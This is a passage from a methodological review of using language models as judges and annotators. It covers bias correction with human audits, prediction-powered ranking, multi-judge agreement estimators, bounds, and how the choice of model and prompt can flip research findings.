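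Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false positives caused by chance, but not those caused by judge bias. In Arawjo's study of 860 essays, the three false differences between topics remained statistically significant after Holm's correction.

### Corrected rankings

If a judge gives yes-or-no grades, is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model, it ranks the models correctly even though the pass rates it gives them are wrong. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is no longer guaranteed with three or more grades. Suppose all of one model's answers deserve a 2, while 60% of another's deserve a 3 and the rest a 1. The second model is better, with an average of 2.2 against 2.0. A judge that marks every 3 as a 2 gives the second model an average of 1.6 and reverses the order, even though it treats both models alike.

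Judges' rankings often differ from people's. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares judge-based rankings with Chatbot Arena's human ranking and reports correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.43 to 0.51, which means that the judge-based and human rankings put roughly 71% to 76% of model pairs in the same order. Some of the disagreement is not judge error, because Arena users ask different questions.

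*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction-powered inference to give each model a range of possible ranks. The method corrects all the models' win rates together and then checks which pairs of models clearly differ. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. If two models don't clearly differ, their ranges overlap. In large samples, all the ranges contain the models' true ranks at once with the chosen probability.

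They tested this on 12 models with votes from Chatbot Arena, using 990 comparisons by humans and 6,336 by GPT-4. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, the most likely rank differed from the human one for 7 models, including the top two. After correction, it differed for 3. The uncorrected rank ranges were also narrower, so the less accurate ranking looked more certain.

Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, used a corrected ranking to help choose a product. Many customers of an Indian shopping app search in a mix of Hindi and English. The team had a language model rewrite these searches in two ways. Version 1 translated them and fixed mistakes, and version 2 also kept Indian terms such as "kurti". People labelled the results of 100 searches, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged about 8,400 more. The measure here is the share of the top four results that were relevant, with partial matches counted as irrelevant:

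| | Existing search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge alone | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Corrected | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), the AI judge alone ranked version 2 slightly ahead of version 1, but version 1 came out ahead after the correction. In a live trial, daily sales rose by 4.07% with version 1 and 1.74% with version 2, which the paper presents as confirmation of the corrected ranking.

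The evidence that the correction identified the better version is weak. The corrected lead is only 0.9 points, and the paper gives no interval for it. Across the six combinations of one, two or four results and strict or loose relevance, the corrected estimates are higher for version 1 in three and for version 2 in the other three. Divekar and Majumder also write that version 2 at first appeared better in the offline analysis, and the version 2 they tested in the trial included an extra rule-based step. After correction, both versions are well ahead of the existing search in all six combinations, but both were already ahead on the judge's scores alone.

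Even when scores are unbiased, the top model's score tends to overstate its performance, because the top model is often one that got lucky. This *winner's curse* gets worse after a correction, because corrected scores are noisier. If ten models all fail 20% of the time, and each corrected rate has an independent standard error of 1.6 points, the lowest of the ten rates will be about 2.5 points too low on average.

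Xu and colleagues estimate the size of this effect by resampling a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models again each time and measuring how far the new winner's score exceeds its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, they lower the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3% and find that 13 of the 173 models belong in the top group. They check the method on 14 benchmarks by choosing the winner with half of the tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The winner's original score is off by 2.4 points on average, and their adjustment reduces this error to 0.7 points. Someone with an AI-graded ranking can do the same check by testing the winner on new prompts with a new audit.

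## When human labels are scarce or absent

Every correction described so far needs human labels, but a team may be able to afford only a few dozen, or none. How much this shortage matters depends on how many human labels the judge can replace.

### How many labels a judge is worth

PPI++, which weights the judge by how informative it is, makes a small audit as precise as a larger sample of purely human labels. The size of that larger sample is:

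effective labels = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of audited responses, N is the number the judge graded, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. With the judge's true error rates for model B, ρ² is about 0.53, so human labels on 300 of 10,000 responses are equivalent to 300 / (1 − 0.53 × 0.97), or about 620, labels without the judge, which saves roughly 320 labels.

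Having the judge grade more responses soon adds little, because the gain can never exceed 1/(1 − ρ²). For B, that limit is about 640 effective labels. If the judge had graded only 3,000 responses, the 300 human labels would still have been equivalent to about 575. Using 10,000 judge grades to save 320 human labels is worthwhile only if a grade costs less than about 3% of the price of a human label. With 3,000 grades, the break-even price is about 9%.

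Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends that researchers aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which the human labels count as about one and a half times as many. He considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using, since the gain in the worst case he measured was only 6%. For yes-or-no labels, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43, respectively.

The same judge can be on either side of these thresholds, because ρ² depends on how common failures are. With its error rates for model A, the judge has a ρ² of 0.67, and 300 labels are equivalent to about 870. If it keeps those error rates but grades the model that fails only 1% of the time, ρ² drops to 0.13 and 300 labels are equivalent to about 340, even though 95% of the judge's grades are correct. Anyone planning a study before labelling starts has to take ρ² from an earlier audit, which should have a similar judge and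 a similar failure rate.

If the target is the gap between two models that answered the same prompts, the relevant ρ is instead the correlation, across prompts, between the difference in the models' human scores and the difference in their judge scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of this correlation.

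This correlation can be lower than the correlation for either model alone. Suppose the gold labels for A and B on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, because both models tend to fail on hard prompts, while the judge's errors on the two responses are unrelated. Taking the difference then removes many of the real failures but leaves the judge's errors in. In the running example, ρ² is 0.43 for the gap, compared with 0.67 for A and 0.53 for B.

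### Twice the data at most

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method that removes the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many responses the judge grades.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. The judge grades by answering the questions itself, and it also gets 900 right, so 100 of its grades are wrong. If both get the same 100 questions wrong, the judge agrees with every answer and flags nothing, which makes it useless. In the best case, the judge is wrong only on questions the model got right, so it flags all 100 failures and 100 correct answers. That gives a ρ² of 0.44, so using the judge makes a set of human labels worth at most 1.8 times as many labels.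 As the failure rate approaches zero, ρ² in this best case approaches 0.5 and the multiplier approaches 2.

The limit applies to the model that fails 1% of the time and is graded wrongly 5% of the time. It also applies to new models that are better than any available judge, which are often the ones people most want to evaluate. It doesn't apply to A or B, which fail 20% of the time and are graded wrongly only 6% and 10% of the time.

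With such models, uncorrected grades can reverse a ranking. Suppose several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge does, and differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks correct answers to those questions as mistakes, so the more accurate models get lower grades. Dorner and colleagues illustrate this on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers and grading the results with GPT-4's answers. Although GPT-4 was 84% accurate, its labels put the models badly out of order.

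In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The factor-of-two limit may not apply when grading is easier than answering, for instance because the judge has a reference answer or only has to check whether a quotation appears in a document.

Later results vary widely. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another, which gave 56 pairs of judge and graded model. On the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, only 6 pairs would have needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit, and on MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none would. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, with a multiplier of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using its grades would have required four times as many human labels as not using them.

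These figures are for the Rogan–Gladen correction, and PPI++ would lose little or nothing with such a judge. However, the comparison favours the judge by treating judge calls as free and assuming an ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers in the audit.

In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains, of 2.7 to 11 times, when estimating accuracy within subgroups such as levels of difficulty. They combine several signals, including judge scores, the model's stated confidence and disagreement among judges. By the formula above, the signals would have to explain at least 63% of the variation in correctness for the smallest gain and 91% for the largest. That is plausible on older benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that strong models can mostly solve, but I would not expect it for a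 new model on tasks that are hard for its judges.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Without human labels, something else has to link the judge's grades to the truth. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that the grades alone are consistent with any true failure rate. Suppose the judge flags 26% of B's responses. If the judge is perfect, B fails 26% of the time, but if it flags 26% of responses regardless of what they contain, B's failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Assuming that the judge flags failures at least as often as sound responses doesn't help, because a judge that ignores content also meets that condition. Without a stronger assumption, a valid 95% confidence interval has to run from 0% to 100% in at least 90% of samples.

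Using several judges may help when human labels are missing. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates from the pattern of their agreement. Their method assumes conditional independence between judges, meaning that their mistakes are unrelated given the true label.

Suppose three such judges grade model A's 10,000 responses, each with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. All three flag 1,459 responses, two flag 543, one flags 1,137, and none flags the other 6,861. If each judge flagged 22% of responses at random, all three would flag the same response only about 106 times. Under the assumption, only the true labels can explain the extra agreement.

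Three judges can produce eight patterns of flags and passes, and the frequencies of these patterns give seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the failure rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. The only solutions are the true one and its mirror image, in which 80% of responses are failures and every judge is usually wrong. Assuming that one of the judges is better than chance rules out the mirror image.

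The method gives wrong estimates when the judges share errors. In the extreme case, the three judges are copies of one model and all flag the same 2,200 responses. The method then estimates that every judge is perfectly accurate and that A fails 22% of the time.

Now suppose 400 of B's sound responses look so much like failures that every judge flags them 90% of the time, just as it does real failures. The method counts them as failures and estimates B's failure rate at 24% instead of 20%. It also estimates each judge's specificity at 94%, when it is really 90%. If A has no such responses, its estimate is correct, and the false gap of four points appears again. Adding more judges that make the same mistake wouldn't reveal the problem, because the flags fit the assumption perfectly.

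Language models often share errors because developers train them on similar data and sometimes on one another's outputs. The best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study shared errors, for example. A panel of judges can therefore provide much less independent evidence than its size suggests. If ten judges' errors have an average correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces the noise about as much as averaging the scores of 1.8 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes filters for panels whose errors overlap, but these need about 100 trusted labels.

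Removing a known bias without human labels is risky. A researcher who knows that judges give long answers higher scores might subtract the effect of length, but people may prefer longer answers as well. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that on a set of machine-written summaries, length correlated with human scores at 0.79, and removing its effect made the judge worse at finding the best candidates. The adjustment helped only on data where people didn't share the judge's preference, and checking whether they share it requires human labels.

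### A weaker independence assumption

Egami and Shin's August 2026 paper, which sets out the general form of DSL, also relaxes Dawid and Skene's assumption. Their estimator, called DMM (debiased inference with multiple imperfect measurements), needs at least three judges. The judges' errors must be independent among items that have the same true label and the same observed features, such as length, topic or a numerical summary of the text. The judges can all do worse on long responses, for example, provided length is one of those features.

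The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate for every kind of text from the pattern of agreement. As in DSL, the rates used for an item come from a model fitted to other items.
2. Rescale each judge's label to (label − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate), which on average equals the true label.
3. Combine the three rescaled labels, M₁, M₂ and M₃, into H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃.
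4. Run the regression with H in place of the unknown true label. If the judged variable is a predictor, each item enters the equations partly as a failure, with weight H, and partly as a sound response, with weight 1 − H.

The formula in step 3 protects the result from small mistakes in step 1. If two of the M's are right on average, a mistake in the other one does not change the average of H. A simple mean of the three would be off by one-third of that mistake.

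For model A and the three independent judges above, the calculation is:

| Judges that flag the response | Responses | H | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,459 | 0.955 | 1,394 |
| 2 | 543 | 1.265 | 687 |
| 1 | 1,137 | −0.136 | −154 |
| 0 | 6,861 | 0.011 | 74 |

The last column adds up to the true 2,000 failures, apart from rounding. Like DSL's adjusted labels, values of H are useful only when averaged.

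Egami and Shin first tested DMM on simulated labels for 12,973 real political advertisements, and made the judges' errors independent by design. The regression estimated how the tone of advertisements differed between Facebook and television. With labels from a majority vote of the three best judges, its 95% intervals contained the true coefficient only 2% of the time, rising to 54% with 15 judges. DMM's intervals contained it about 95% of the time. DMM's typical error was 40% larger than that of a regression on the true labels when it used three judges, and about the same when it used 13.

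The harder test used the 1,412 Chinese complaints described earlier, where nobody could guarantee independence. DMM gave a coefficient of −0.84 without using expert labels in the estimation, compared with −1.04 from the experts' labels. Its intervals contained the expert result in 86% of resamples, far more often than those from any single judge but less often than DSL's (98%).

The interval is wrong one time in seven instead of one in twenty, which I would expect when the judges share some errors. Two of the three judges were GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, although the paper advises choosing judges from different model families. It also suggests treating related models as a single group and adding human raters who can't see the machine labels, even if those raters make more mistakes than the models.

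With exactly three judges, the data cannot contradict the independence assumption, because there are seven unknowns and only seven numbers to fit. Four judges supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six checks. The researcher can compare the predicted frequency of each pattern of grades with the observed one, or rerun the analysis with every set of three judges and see whether the results agree. A failed check is good evidence against the assumption, but passing proves little because judges that all misgrade the same 400 responses would still pass.

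Even a small audit lets the researcher check whether two judges miss the same failures more often than chance would explain. The audit can also correct DMM's result, using DMM's output as the prediction in the DSL formula. Because the audit is random, the estimate is then valid whether or not the judges' errors are independent, and DMM affects only its precision.

### Bounds instead of an estimate

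A researcher who doubts the independence assumption may still be willing to say that the judge isn't terrible. If its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that the true rate θ must satisfy:

(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a

Here p is the judged rate. The upper bound holds because the judge flags at least a fraction a of the failures, so p is at least a × θ. The lower bound comes from the case where the judge catches every failure and raises as many false alarms as b allows.

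Suppose the researcher is confident that the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.85 and its specificity at least 0.90 for both models. Model A's failure rate is then between 13% and 26%, and B's is between 18% and 31%. The true gap could be anything from 8 points in B's favour to 17 points in A's. If both minimums were 0.95, the ranges would be 18% to 23% for A and 22% to 27% for B. These still overlap slightly, so the researcher still couldn't conclude that B is worse.

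The bounds are wide because they allow for any pattern of shared error among judges. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer apply them to 1,000 texts. Experts had marked 65% of the texts as toxic, and GPT-4 marked 56%. With limits set at the error rates measured on the same texts, the bounds were 50% and 71%. Allowing for uncertainty in those error rates widened the bounds to 47% and 74%.

The same example shows the value of saving each judge's label and not just the number of votes. Two weaker judges had also labelled the texts, and bounds based only on how many of the three judges marked each text as toxic ran from 35% to 73%. For another 28,194 texts, only the vote counts remained, and the bounds ran from 55% to 100%.

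People can tighten the bounds by labeling a few responses on which the judges agree. Suppose they read a random sample of the 1,459 responses from A that all three judges flagged, and another of the 6,861 that none flagged. If they establish that at least 95% of the first group are failures and at least 98% of the second are sound, A's failure rate must be between 14% and 33%, regardless of how many errors the judges made on the remaining responses.

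Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use limits of this kind to get a single estimate from a small audit. Their method is like maximum likelihood adjustment, but considers only error rates within limits set by the human labels. Suppose a team has 30 labels for B. The raters find 6 failures, 5 of which the judge caught, and 24 sound responses, 2 of which it flagged. The method would allow a sensitivity between 57% and 91% and a specificity between 81% and 95%.

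These are 75% intervals, so each will exclude the true value about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias in exchange for less noise. In their tests, the mean squared error was at most about 9% lower than with comparable methods, about the reduction that 10% more human labels would give. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and setting separate limits for each group lowered the error by up to about 30%.

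The method can't fully replace the audit. Without human labels, the limits would have to come from another source, and every failure rate within the bounds would be equally consistent with the judge's labels.

### How much uneven error would erase the gap?

When the labels can't support a correction, a researcher can still calculate how uneven the judge's errors would have to be to explain the finding. This is a *tipping-point analysis*. For a gap between two models, the starting point is:

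true gap = judged gap − (average error for B − average error for A)

In the running example, the judged gap is 4 points. It disappears if the judge overstates B's failure rate by 4 points more than it overstates A's. Translating this into error rates makes it easier to tell whether that is plausible. If both models truly fail at the same rate θ, the judge can produce a gap by raising more false alarms on B's sound responses or by missing more of A's failures:

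difference in false-alarm rates needed = judged gap / (1 − θ)

difference in miss rates needed = judged gap / θ

The table is for a judge that flags 22% of A's responses and would have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 if it treated the models alike. The last column gives the number of human labels per model that would usually be enough to rule out an error difference of that size, if the judge does treat the models alike and its errors vary about as much as in the running example.

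| Judged gap | Extra false-alarm rate for B that erases it | Extra miss rate for A that erases it | Labels per model to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 5 points | 16 points | about 770 |
| 10 points | 12.5 points | 31 points | about 120 |
| 20 points | 25 points | 46 points | about 30 |

A false-alarm rate of 10% for B and 5% for A is therefore enough to erase the 4-point gap. A smaller difference in the false-alarm rates, 3.5 points, would make the gap statistically insignificant by lowering the bottom of the naive interval from 2.8 points to zero.

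In practice, these differences can be much larger. On Fiedler's biology questions, the judges' rates of accepting correct answers differed by more than 20 points between the two models. Without an audit, a 4-point gap is weak evidence that B is worse. A 20-point gap is much harder to attribute to judge error alone, because the judge would have to wrongly flag 30% of B's sound responses and only 5% of A's.

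A researcher who knows only the agreement rate has to assume the worst possible pattern of errors when calculating the tipping point. Dorner and colleagues show that when a judge agrees with people on a share r of each model's responses, only gaps larger than 2 × (1 − r) are certain to have the right sign. That guarantee covers a 2-point gap only if the judge agrees with people on more than 99% of responses.

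The same reasoning works for a regression with a judged outcome. Judge error would account for the entire reported coefficient if regressing that error on the same predictors gave an equal coefficient. For example, a researcher who reports that failures rise by 3 points for every extra 100 words could audit short and long responses to check whether the judge's overstatement of the failure rate also rises by 3 points per 100 words.

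## How the choice of judge and prompt changes the finding

Before a researcher can audit a judge or correct its grades, someone has to choose the judge model, write its prompt, set its temperature (how randomly it picks words) and decide how to turn its reply into a label. Two careful researchers can make different choices and reach different conclusions from the same responses. A researcher who dislikes a result can also keep changing the setup until the result changes.

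### Choices made before any analysis

Yang and Wang re-analyzed Russian television news with eight models, changing only the model, and two of the eight reversed the published finding. Prompt wording can matter as much. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* reports that small design choices, such as prompt phrasing or model choice, shifted results in its tests by 12 to 85 percentage points.

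Even the number of items in each prompt can change a judge's answers. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. Chatbots weren't widely available then, so people presumably wrote all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked none of the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 13 when it received ten per prompt.

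Temperature usually matters less. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade how AI agents use software tools, varying the temperature between 0.3 and 1.0 changed the judges' alignment scores by at most 0.6 points. A temperature of zero makes a judge more consistent, but the judge can still repeat the same mistake. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, setting the temperature to zero raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with itself from 94.5% to 98%. The best of the 11 judge configurations still matched the human labels only 84% of the time.

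Researchers rarely report how they parsed the judge's replies, yet parsing alone can reverse a comparison. Suppose the judge in the running example explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, and a length limit cuts off 500 of the 2,600 replies that would have flagged model B's outputs. If the software counts an unreadable reply as a pass, B's judged failure rate falls from 26% to 21%, just below A's 22%. If it excludes those replies, B's rate is 22.1%, almost the same as A's.

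### The 37-task replication

The largest study of these choices is *Large Language Model Hacking*, by Joachim Baumann and colleagues. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

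The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses. Each one compared two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, and asked whether one group had a larger share of positive labels. They ran a logistic regression with the human labels and repeated it with the labels from each model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human one in significance or direction:

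| Labels from | False findings | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of the false finding rate and the share of real effects that the labels missed or reversed. The widely quoted 31% is therefore the share of wrong conclusions a researcher should expect if half of the hypotheses are true.

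Larger models missed and reversed fewer effects, but they didn't reliably produce fewer false findings. The smallest and largest Llama models both had a false-finding rate of 26%, against 8% for random labels. The models' mistakes often favoured one group, while random labels favour neither, although they are useless for finding real effects.

These errors happen by accident, when someone picks a model and prompt without looking at the result. Someone who tries every combination and reports only the most convenient one can usually get the result they want. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination produced a false one. Where the human labels did show an effect, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one gave a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

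Some of those configurations used tiny models, which a reviewer might question. With only the seven best models, at least one configuration still produced a false effect for 70% of the null hypotheses, although reversals fell to 20%. Requiring the false effect to appear with two different prompts for the same top model reduced the 70% figure only to 59%.

### What predicted a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues ran another regression to see which conclusions were likely to be wrong. Whether the human labels had shown a significant difference accounted for 57% of the variation the regression explained, the task for 21%, the p-value's distance from 0.05 for 10%, and the F1 score of the model's labels for 8%. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues.

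Prompt design accounted for about 0.1%, but this figure doesn't capture the full effect of prompts. The regression compared only broad types of prompt, such as those with and without worked examples. It also held F1 constant, so any benefit from a prompt that made the labels more accurate was counted as an effect of F1. The best and worst prompts for the same model and task differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average.

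Together, the predictors explained only 15% of the variation. The regression's residuals imply that only about 18% of the individual tests were wrong, so always guessing "correct" would have been right about 82% of the time. The regression classified 83% of conclusions correctly. The paper calls this strong performance, but nobody could use these predictors to tell which findings to trust.

That 18% is much lower than the headline rates of 31% to 50% because it comes from pooled tests, which are mostly from a few tasks with dozens of categories. The headline rates weight every task equally, and weight null and real effects equally within each task.

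### What counts as the truth

The benchmark treats a difference as real if it is significant in the full set of human labels and as absent otherwise, but significance doesn't establish whether an effect exists. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the benchmark records a false finding, even though the two results are nearly the same and the effect may well be real.

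Some of the reported errors are of this kind. In a direct comparison of the two estimates, using the test described earlier, GPT-4o's differed significantly from the human one in 61% of its wrong conclusions but in only 45% of its false findings. Counting only significant differences as errors would therefore cut its false finding rate by more than half. That would understate the model's errors, because the test can miss a real difference when the data set is small.

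The definition can't explain everything, though. The models' errors must often have differed between the groups, because the models produced false findings in close to 70% of cases where the human p-value was just above 0.05. If a judge's errors were unrelated to the groups, they would shrink the effect on average, and the judge would produce false findings in less than half of these cases. A judge as accurate as the one in the running example would do so in about 24% of them.

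The researchers also estimated the probability that each effect exists in the wider population, instead of using the 0.05 cut-off. This raised GPT-4o's false finding rate from 20% to 31% and lowered the rate of missed effects, because many human results just under 0.05 were probably flukes. The overall risk hardly changed. (The 20% differs from the 26% in the table, perhaps because this check pooled the hypotheses.)

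The quality of the human labels could raise or lower the error rates. The researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones. But more than a third of the tasks had only one human label per text, and any mistake in those labels counts against the model. In one task, the correct label was a fact about a tweet's author that the text may not reveal.

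### Twenty-one remedies

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 remedies that use 25 to 1,000 human labels. Each remedy combined one of three ways of choosing the texts for people to label with one of three ways of using those labels. Remedies that also used model labels added one of three ways of choosing the model.

Replacing the model's label with the human one wherever a human label exists, as many researchers would, gave false finding rates of 30% to 38%, because a few hundred correct labels can't offset the errors in thousands of others.

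The two corrections, DSL (the regression correction described earlier) and confidence-driven inference, did much better. Confidence-driven inference sends people the texts the model is most likely to have got wrong, then corrects for that uneven selection. It cut the false finding rate to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but its rate of missed effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected mixtures.

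Correction misses more real effects mostly because the audit is small. In the running example, 300 human labels per model gave a corrected gap with a standard error of 2.4 points. A study of that size would miss a real gap of 3 points about three times out of four, while human labels on all 20,000 responses would almost always detect it. The benchmark treats the result from the full human data as the truth, so each such miss counts as an error. The uncorrected mixtures detect more effects partly because their intervals are too narrow.

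Surprisingly, human labels alone did best. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any correction. With only 100 labels, the false finding rate was about 10%. The paper concludes that researchers should use models sparingly and spend their effort on human labels.

That advice may be too pessimistic for current judges. In theory, a well-weighted correction is at least as precise in large samples as human labels alone, so when human labels alone do better, that suggests weak judges, small audits or unstable software settings. Wang and Li used newer judges and found that DSL had a smaller typical error than human labels alone on all three of their data sets.

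Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled texts lowered the overall risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. How the researchers chose the texts for human labelling made little difference.

### Do newer models change this?

The models in the replication are now well behind the best ones. The researchers also capped each answer at 20 tokens (short pieces of words), which left the models no room to reason, and set the temperature to zero. There doesn't seem to be a replication of similar size with 2026 models, so we don't know what the 31% would be today.

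Newer models don't always label text better. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) compared models' labels with experts' labels for features such as metaphor and politically charged language. GPT-5-chat had an F1 of 0.80 and GPT-4o 0.79. Turning on reasoning lowered the score by 2 to 4 points, possibly because it led the models to unusual readings. These tasks are partly subjective, so disagreement among people may limit how high any score can go.

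The study by Thomas and colleagues is the closest thing to a newer replication. It tested 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026 on two tasks where there was no effect to find, using 11 configurations, including prompts that hinted at the desired answer. On the peer-review task, 23 of 197 combinations of model and configuration marked at least 3% of the human-written reviews as AI-written. None of these 23 involved the five newest models, from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards.

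In the other task, the models read two days of a person's food diary and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in half of the pairs in the full data, so a researcher claiming that a diet programme began between the two days would want the models to pick the second day more than half the time. The highest rate at which they picked it was 63%, and only two of the 184 rates reached the 59% needed for significance in a one-sided test on 100 pairs.

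This is encouraging compared with 2025, when false effects could be found almost everywhere, but the tests are very different. Thomas and colleagues estimated a single rate from 100 items, while Baumann and colleagues compared groups in data sets of up to 10,000 texts. A small bias is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample. Comparing groups also brings in errors that differ between them, and the newer study doesn't show that current models have stopped making such errors.

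### Fixing the configuration in advance

Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before seeing any results, can prevent selective reporting. It protects less when the judge is an AI, because a researcher can run the judge privately, find a configuration that gives the result they want, and then register it.

Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the study for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it along with a rule that determines which future models qualify, and runs the final analysis on the first qualifying model released. In their data, the median wait would have been about ten days.

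Waiting to see whether the next model repeats a result would reportedly have blocked 17 of 23 false results on the peer reviews and 32 of 44 on the food diaries. The food diary figure is weak evidence for this check. Any rate of 53% or more counted as a false result, and about a quarter of all the rates reached that level. By chance alone, the next model would therefore fail to repeat a false result about 76% of the time, close to the observed 73%. On the peer reviews, false results carried over to the next model more often than chance would predict, so waiting for a new model doesn't remove every bias.

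The argument for the method doesn't depend on those numbers, since nobody can search for a convenient result from an unreleased model. For most studies, a thorough ordinary registration would already be an improvement. It should include:

- the model, its exact version and what to do if the provider withdraws it
- the full prompt, the sampling settings and the number of items per prompt
- what counts as a valid reply, how often to retry, and how to treat replies that remain invalid
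- the share of invalid replies at which to abandon the model
- the hypotheses, the statistical tests and the plan for the human audit

Using someone else's defaults also leaves fewer settings to vary. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for comparing models in pairs, comes with a tuned setup that fixes the prompt, the scoring scale and the order of the answers.

A study needs both registration and a statistical correction. Registration prevents researchers from searching for convenient errors, but it doesn't remove the judge's own errors. The judge in the running example would still have put B four points behind A if a researcher had registered it a year ahead. A statistical correction removes the bias on average, but a researcher who corrects ten judges' results and reports the most striking one is still choosing among random errors.

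### Reporting and averaging several configurations

Baumann and colleagues also recommend running the analysis with several models and prompts and reporting all the results. A wide spread, like the one in the Russian news data, is a warning against relying on the result from any single model and prompt.

A narrow spread is less informative than a wide one because models share errors. For example, scores from all eight of Yang and Wang's models showed that the reading programme worked, but each set gave a smaller effect than the human scores did. Thomas and colleagues add that the researcher still decides which configurations to run, so a reassuring set of results can be as selective as a single result. The list of configurations should therefore be in the registration.

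Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the configurations share. Suppose ten configurations each show a false gap between A and B, made up of a shared error of 3 points and an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to about 0.6 points but leaves the shared 3 points unchanged, so the result looks more stable but is still wrong.

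Repeating the same judge and prompt helps least. In *LifeSearch*, a majority vote over repeated runs added at most 0.42 points of accuracy, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges' consistency scores barely varied over ten runs. Using different models and prompts produces more varied errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* cites work by Doshi and colleagues in which combining several AI models, prompts and assigned roles brought evaluations of business models closer to those of experts.

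Some studies now use another model only when the judges disagree. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 label each case, and GPT-6 Astra chooses the label when they disagree. This process doesn't catch cases where all three give the same wrong label, because those cases aren't sent to GPT-6 Astra.

With a random audit, it is better to correct each configuration's estimate before comparing the estimates. The corrected estimates should differ only by chance, and a more accurate judge will give a narrower interval. The researcher can safely choose the main configuration by its accuracy on separate tuning items, as long as nobody has looked at the finding.

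### When the judge changes

Providers regularly replace their models, and Fang and colleagues warn that a hosted model can change without notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested switching a judge of written proposals from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 while keeping everything else the same. The new version gave 93% of the proposals one identical score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others. Picking the top 30% at random would have replaced about 70%. The paper also disputes the common belief that newer judges are simply stricter, so a researcher can't correct for a version change just by adjusting the passing score.

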